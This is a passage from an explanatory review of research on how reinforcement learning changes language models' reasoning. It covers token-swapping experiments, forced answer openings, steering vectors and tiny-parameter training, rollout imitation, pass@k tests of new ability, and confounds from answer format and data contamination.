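One of these can be true without the others. For example, training could alter only a few tokens, but by a rule that takes billions of parameters to compute, or it could alter every token by changing only a few parameters.

A successful transfer directly supports only the claim about direction. If a small model's logit difference makes a large model more accurate, the tokens that training made more likely in the small model must often be good choices for the large one too. The transfer doesn't show how many parameters the change requires, because two complete networks recompute the difference at every position. It also doesn't show whether training added new ability, since the trained source may supply something the target lacked. Differences from supervised training also transfer, including one from a model trained on 800,000 solutions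 by the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so a change can transfer even if producing it took a great deal of information.

### Swapping tokens between the two models

RAST's test of token agreement suggested that reinforcement learning changes few tokens, but didn't show that those tokens cause the gain. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by a team at Alibaba, tests whether they do by swapping tokens between Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. One is the SimpleRL-Zoo model that RAST used for comparison. The other was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that allows larger changes and has no penalty for drift.

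The team first compared the base and trained models' predictions on text written by the trained model. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the KL divergence that is zero when two distributions agree and never exceeds about 0.69. It was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for the SimpleRL-Zoo model and 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions, so the sparsity isn't just due to mathematical text being easy to predict.

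In the swaps, one model writes the answer while a program compares both models' predictions at every position. When the predictions diverge by more than a threshold, the other model supplies the next token. The table gives accuracy in percent and the average number of tokens per answer that the swaps actually changed.

| Training and test | Base | Trained | Base with trained model's tokens | Tokens changed | Trained with base model's tokens | Tokens changed |
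|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo, AIME 2024 | 8.2 | 25.5 | above 25 | 38 (3.9%) | below 8.3 | 29 (5.0%) |
| SimpleRL-Zoo, AIME 2025 | 5.3 | 12.7 | above 14 | 13 (1.5%) | below 4 | 31 (4.7%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 8.2 | 44.8 | above 44 | 280 (7.8%) | below 8.5 | 173 (10.1%) |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 5.0 | 32.0 | above 33 | 230 (6.5%) | below 4.5 | 181 (9.9%) |

Swapping a few tokens from the trained model into the base model's output gives the base model the whole gain, and swapping a few base-model tokens into the trained model's output removes it. Accuracy changed gradually as more tokens were swapped, so no single token was decisive. Most of the base-model tokens that lowered accuracy looked reasonable to a human reader.

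This is strong evidence that the gain depends on few tokens, but the experiment has to run the whole trained model at every position to find them. The word alone doesn't identify them, because "the" is among the most common tokens at positions where the models disagree, yet the models agree at most of its occurrences.

Where the SimpleRL-Zoo model and its base model rank different tokens first, the trained model's top token is among the base model's top three more than 90% of the time. However, three options at each of 38 positions make more than 10^18 combinations. Many of these may lead to a correct answer, but choosing one that does could still require a detailed understanding of the problem.

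### The first words of an answer

In some models, most of the gain comes from the first few words of the answer. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made base models begin every answer with the same two tokens and then continue freely. Starting with a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay", raised the accuracy of Ai2's Olmo-3-7B on MATH500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. Starting with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B from 72% to 87%, about the same as its trained version.

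They found these openings without using any correct answers. From 20 openings that the base model was already likely to write, they kept the one whose sampled answers agreed with each other most often on 30 practice problems.

They also had one Olmo model write the opening, up to two tokens after the first blank line, and another write the rest.

| Opening | Rest of the answer | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
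| Base | Base | 41.7 |
| Base | Trained | 43.7 |
| Trained | Trained | 75.1 |
| Trained | Base | 77.7 |

When given the trained model's opening, the base model did at least as well as the trained model. Its 2.6-point lead is small, considering the standard errors of about 1.5 points on each score, and the trained model ran out of tokens slightly more often.

The 43.7% is weaker evidence because a base answer can be complete before its first blank line, as when the model writes only "Answer:" and a wrong number. The trained model then has nothing left to change. The two models' predictions on the same text are better evidence that training left the rest unchanged. They differed most at the first two tokens and very little afterwards.

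For this model, the change is simple in a strong sense, because the same opening works on almost any problem. Wang, Dravid and colleagues got the model to write this opening about 95% of the time without reinforcement learning, by using ten prompts to edit one weight matrix in the last layer. The edited model's accuracy was close to the accuracy with the opening forced.

The opening works because of the model's earlier training. Ai2's mid-training data includes reasoning examples generated by other models, and 83% of them begin with "Okay". The researchers repeated part of the mid-training with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout the data. An opening with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% on MATH500, compared with 2.4% with the original data. Reinforcement learning on Olmo therefore seems mainly to trigger a way of reasoning that the base model had learned by imitation.

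Other models respond differently. None of the tested openings raised Llama 3.1 8B above 2% without worked examples in the prompt, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained at most three points. The opening had no effect on Olmo-3-7B-Think, which had already learned to reason at length in post-training. An opening is therefore unlikely to explain the gains from pairs such as JustRL and DeepScaleR, whose models already wrote long solutions before reinforcement learning.

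### How few parameters are enough

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all of a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one new vector per layer. After each layer, the model adds that layer's vector to its internal state, whatever the text. In an 8B model, the vectors contain about 131,000 numbers, or 0.0016% of the parameters. According to the published abstract, the vectors match full training. The detailed results for training and testing on GSM8K, from an earlier version of the paper, are slightly less favourable.

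| Model | Untrained | One vector per layer | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 |

The vectors recover 88 to 100% of the gain from full training. On MATH, they score up to eight points higher than full training in some cases and about five points lower in others.

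But the scores near 1% clearly understate ability. The evaluation counted an answer only if the model put it in a box, and Lin and colleagues measured 56.6% on GSM8K for the same Llama base model. With that figure as the baseline, the vectors gain 13.8 points and full training gains 19.9, so the vectors recover about 69% of the gain instead of 92%. The comparison is rough because it combines two evaluations, but it suggests that the vectors are better at fixing how answers are presented than at reproducing the other effects of full training.

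A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), reports scores averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 14.3% when sampled, 42.9% with the vectors and 43.8% after full training. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 11.7%, 25.8% and 26.4%. Greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely token, raised the Qwen model to 24.8% and the Llama model to 21.5% without any training. That is 36% of the gain from full training for Qwen and 67% for Llama, so much of the improvement may come from choosing unlikely tokens less often.

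A vector in the last layer alone closed about half of the Qwen model's gap. It mostly made the model begin its answers with "To". Just putting that word at the start of each answer raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the last-layer vector's gain.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reduced the number of trained parameters much further. Its method splits each weight matrix into its main directions, as in singular value decomposition, and recombines them in fixed random ways. Training adjusts only the strength of each combination. Many matrices can share the same few strengths, so changing 13 numbers can alter every matrix in the network. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks after GRPO.

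| Parameters trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All (7.6 billion) | 55.2 | 59.5 |

With 13 parameters, the Instruct model gets 66% of the gain from full training, and with 196 it gets 87%. The mathematics model, which hasn't had instruction training, gets only 29% with 196 parameters and 80% with 100,352. The number of parameters needed seems to depend on how much is left to learn. Small gaps between rows mean little because the scores in the first and last rows come from Zeng and colleagues' evaluation.

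The best-known result from this work is that training 13 parameters raises the Instruct model's GSM8K accuracy from 76% to 91%. But in the wider comparison, the same untrained model scores 88.2% and the 13-parameter version scores 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. Most of the 15-point gain may come from how the first test measured the starting score.

Small updates should also be enough in theory, because the rewards carry little information. Morris and colleagues point out that a reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit. Their GSM8K runs sampled four answers to each of 7,500 problems and went through the data three times, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes. A written solution contains far more information than a single reward, and training a model to imitate it doesn't separate the details that matter from the rest. In their experiments, supervised training of 13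 parameters reached only 83% on GSM8K.

However, a small change can trigger a complicated procedure. The 13 numbers improve reasoning only because of how the model's billions of existing parameters respond to them. The result limits how much training has to add, but the behaviour that training produces could still be complex.

### The same direction in different models

Steering vectors can also test whether the change has the same direction in different models. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* moved complete sets of vectors between the base, instruction-tuned and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5, and between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The recovery rate, which compares each transfer with vectors trained for the target model itself, ranged from −34% to 94% over 14 transfers and averaged 37%.

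Vectors from a base model recovered 58% on average in the other versions, while vectors from the instruction-tuned and mathematics versions recovered about 26%. Qin and colleagues suggested something similar about diffusion models, that a descendant keeps the structure an older difference relies on. Much of the direction is therefore specific to one model, even among closely related models.

The study may also help explain why logit differences transfer more widely than weight differences. Vectors trained separately at different layers of the Qwen model gave similar accuracy. As one layer's vector passed through later layers, its effect became nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained there. But at the end of the network, the average effects of vectors from all but the last layer had cosine similarities of at least 0.75. Different internal changes can thus change the output in similar directions,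 and transferring a logit difference requires only that the outputs match.

The outputs also agree only partly. Agreement varied between pairs of model sizes in RAST, and Fu and colleagues found it mainly among the largest changes. Some transfers between model generations or distant checkpoints failed altogether.

In *PRISM*, reinforcement learning changed the same parts of the network with or without mid-training, but it worked well only after mid-training. Two updates can therefore be alike in size and location but differ in effect. What the model had learned before also mattered more than the choice of problems for reinforcement learning. When the mid-training data included science, reinforcement learning later added 17 to 28 points on GPQA, while changing the mixture of those problems made a difference of less than two points.

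### Passing on the gain through saved answers

A gain from reinforcement learning can also be transferred to another model without subtracting logits or weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved every answer that Qwen3-1.7B wrote during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model to imitate all the answers, right and wrong, in their original order, without using the rewards.

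The copy followed the original's progress closely, with an average gap of 0.2 to 1.1 points on tests of mathematics, science and logic puzzles. The wrong answers did little harm because imitating all of the improved model's answers, right or wrong, brings the copy closer to that model's overall behaviour. Repeating the original reinforcement learning updates on the saved answers worked much worse. Without a correction for the growing difference between the two models, accuracy fell to nearly zero by step 100.

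Training the copy repeatedly on only the last batch of 4,096 answers brought it within one point of the original. A smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, needed the last 50 batches to come that close on GSM8K. Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into finding better answers, which a model can then learn quickly.

On two mathematics benchmarks, training Qwen3-0.6B on the same answers worked about as well as training it on new answers from the finished 1.7B model. There is no comparison with reinforcement learning on the 0.6B model itself, so it is unknown how much of the gain from reinforcement learning the answers recovered. Text can pass on both simple and complicated skills, so the easy transfer of a gain between models is weak evidence that the change behind it is simple.

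### Whether the base model could already do it

Researchers usually test whether training added a new ability by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) did this with 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. Its single attempts were correct 23.5% of the time, too often for guessing to explain. For these problems, training made the model more reliable without giving it a new ability.

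The same study concludes that short training mainly fixes formatting and makes existing skills easier to use, while longer training can add a modest amount of reasoning ability. Earlier results are also mixed. DeepScaleR's lead over its starting model almost disappeared with more attempts, but the lead of Zeng and colleagues' Mistral model did not.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning adds new ability comes from *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applied it directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. Early in training, the model began to solve problems that the untrained model had missed in 1,024 attempts. This raised pass@1024, the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, which should hardly change if training only makes existing solutions more likely. Pass@1024 then levelled off while accuracy on single attempts kept improving, so most of the later gain came from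 solving the same range of problems more reliably.

This result conflicts with the idea that new ability appears only after long training. But the result may not reflect new ability, because a model also learns early in training to finish its answers and present them properly. A base model that rarely does either could fail some problems even in 1,024 attempts. *Ring-Zero* itself describes the new patterns as dormant since pretraining.

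*PRISM* reports that a mid-trained IBM Granite model gradually solved problems it couldn't solve at the start of reinforcement learning, and was still improving after hundreds of steps. The strength of this evidence depends on how many attempts the model had at each problem. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has less than a 1% chance of solving it in eight attempts, but a 64% chance in 1,024.

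Allowing many attempts can also make a base model look more capable than it is. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 tries. If a base model catches up with a trained model only at very high k, it may have found the right number without a valid solution. Checking the reasoning in the successful attempts would show whether it did.

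In Sheng and colleagues' experiment, more attempts didn't close the gap between the base and trained models on logic puzzles. Averaged over pass@k for k from 1 to 32, the trained Qwen3-1.7B led its base model by 71.9 points, a much larger lead than any on mathematics. However, thirty-two attempts aren't many, and the base model may also have struggled with the answer format.

Reinforcement learning also has difficulty teaching completely new skills, because GRPO learns nothing from questions that the model always gets wrong. It can make progress on those questions only if practice on easier ones makes a first success possible. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) addresses this by adding a few of a teacher's solutions to problems near the limit of what the model can solve, then continuing with reinforcement learning. Any ability gained this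 way may come partly from imitating the teacher, so it can't show what reinforcement learning does by itself.

### Answer format and the choice of model

Format can account for a large part of a measured gain, but the share varies greatly. For the Llama base model in the steering experiment, correcting the starting score to 56.6% would remove about three quarters of the 75-point GSM8K gain from full training. On MATH500 with one prompt, 94% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses contained no final answer that the evaluation could extract.

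The prompt also affects models after training. Wang, Dravid and colleagues trained Olmo-3-32B with reinforcement learning, and it scored 89.7% on MATH500 with its training prompt but 54.3% with another. Forcing it to begin its response to the other prompt with its usual opening raised its score to 92.4%. Even pass@k, which should be less sensitive to the prompt, can change a lot. With an unfamiliar prompt, their trained Qwen3-14B solved 15.7% of AIME 2025 problems within 16 attempts, and forcing a suitable opening raised this to 38.9%. A model that fails to solve a problem in a test may therefore be able to solve it with a different prompt.

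But format explains only part of the gain. Four worked examples in the prompt show a model how to present its answer, yet the untrained Olmo-3-32B scored only 44.4% with them. Adding the "Okay" opening raised its score to 87.0%. The opening must have changed how the model worked on the problems, perhaps by replacing the short style of the examples with longer reasoning.

Random rewards test more directly whether training teaches a model anything about right answers. Shao and colleagues, whose work Wang, Dravid and colleagues discuss, found that reinforcement learning with such rewards can still improve reasoning in some models. Because the rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, the gain must come from strengthening behaviours the model already had. This is a serious problem for studies that test only such models, since they may be measuring how easily training strengthens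 a useful existing behaviour.

Qwen models may also improve so easily because of contamination, meaning that test problems or close copies were in their pretraining data. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen needed fewer trained parameters than Llama on GSM8K at every size, and suggest that it may have been trained on similar problems. If so, a tiny update might only help the model recall what it had memorised.

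But memorised test problems can't explain all the results. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, before the AIME 2025 contest, and DAPO still raised the 32B model from 5% to 32% on that test. They also can't fully explain at least one transfer. DeepSeek released R1-Distill-7B shortly before the contest, and the JustRL policy shift improved it more on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024.

The findings also extend beyond Qwen, though unevenly. Forced openings worked on Olmo and, with some prompts, on SmolLM3. Steering vectors worked on Llama, and RAST improved a 70B Llama model. *PRISM* tested Granite, Llama, Mistral and Nemotron-H models, and reinforcement learning applied directly to most of the base models left their AIME scores near zero. Mid-training on 27 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and science, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the models' average over six reasoning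 benchmarks from under 12% to between 29 and 42%. A model's family seems to matter less than whether it has already been trained on a large amount of worked reasoning.
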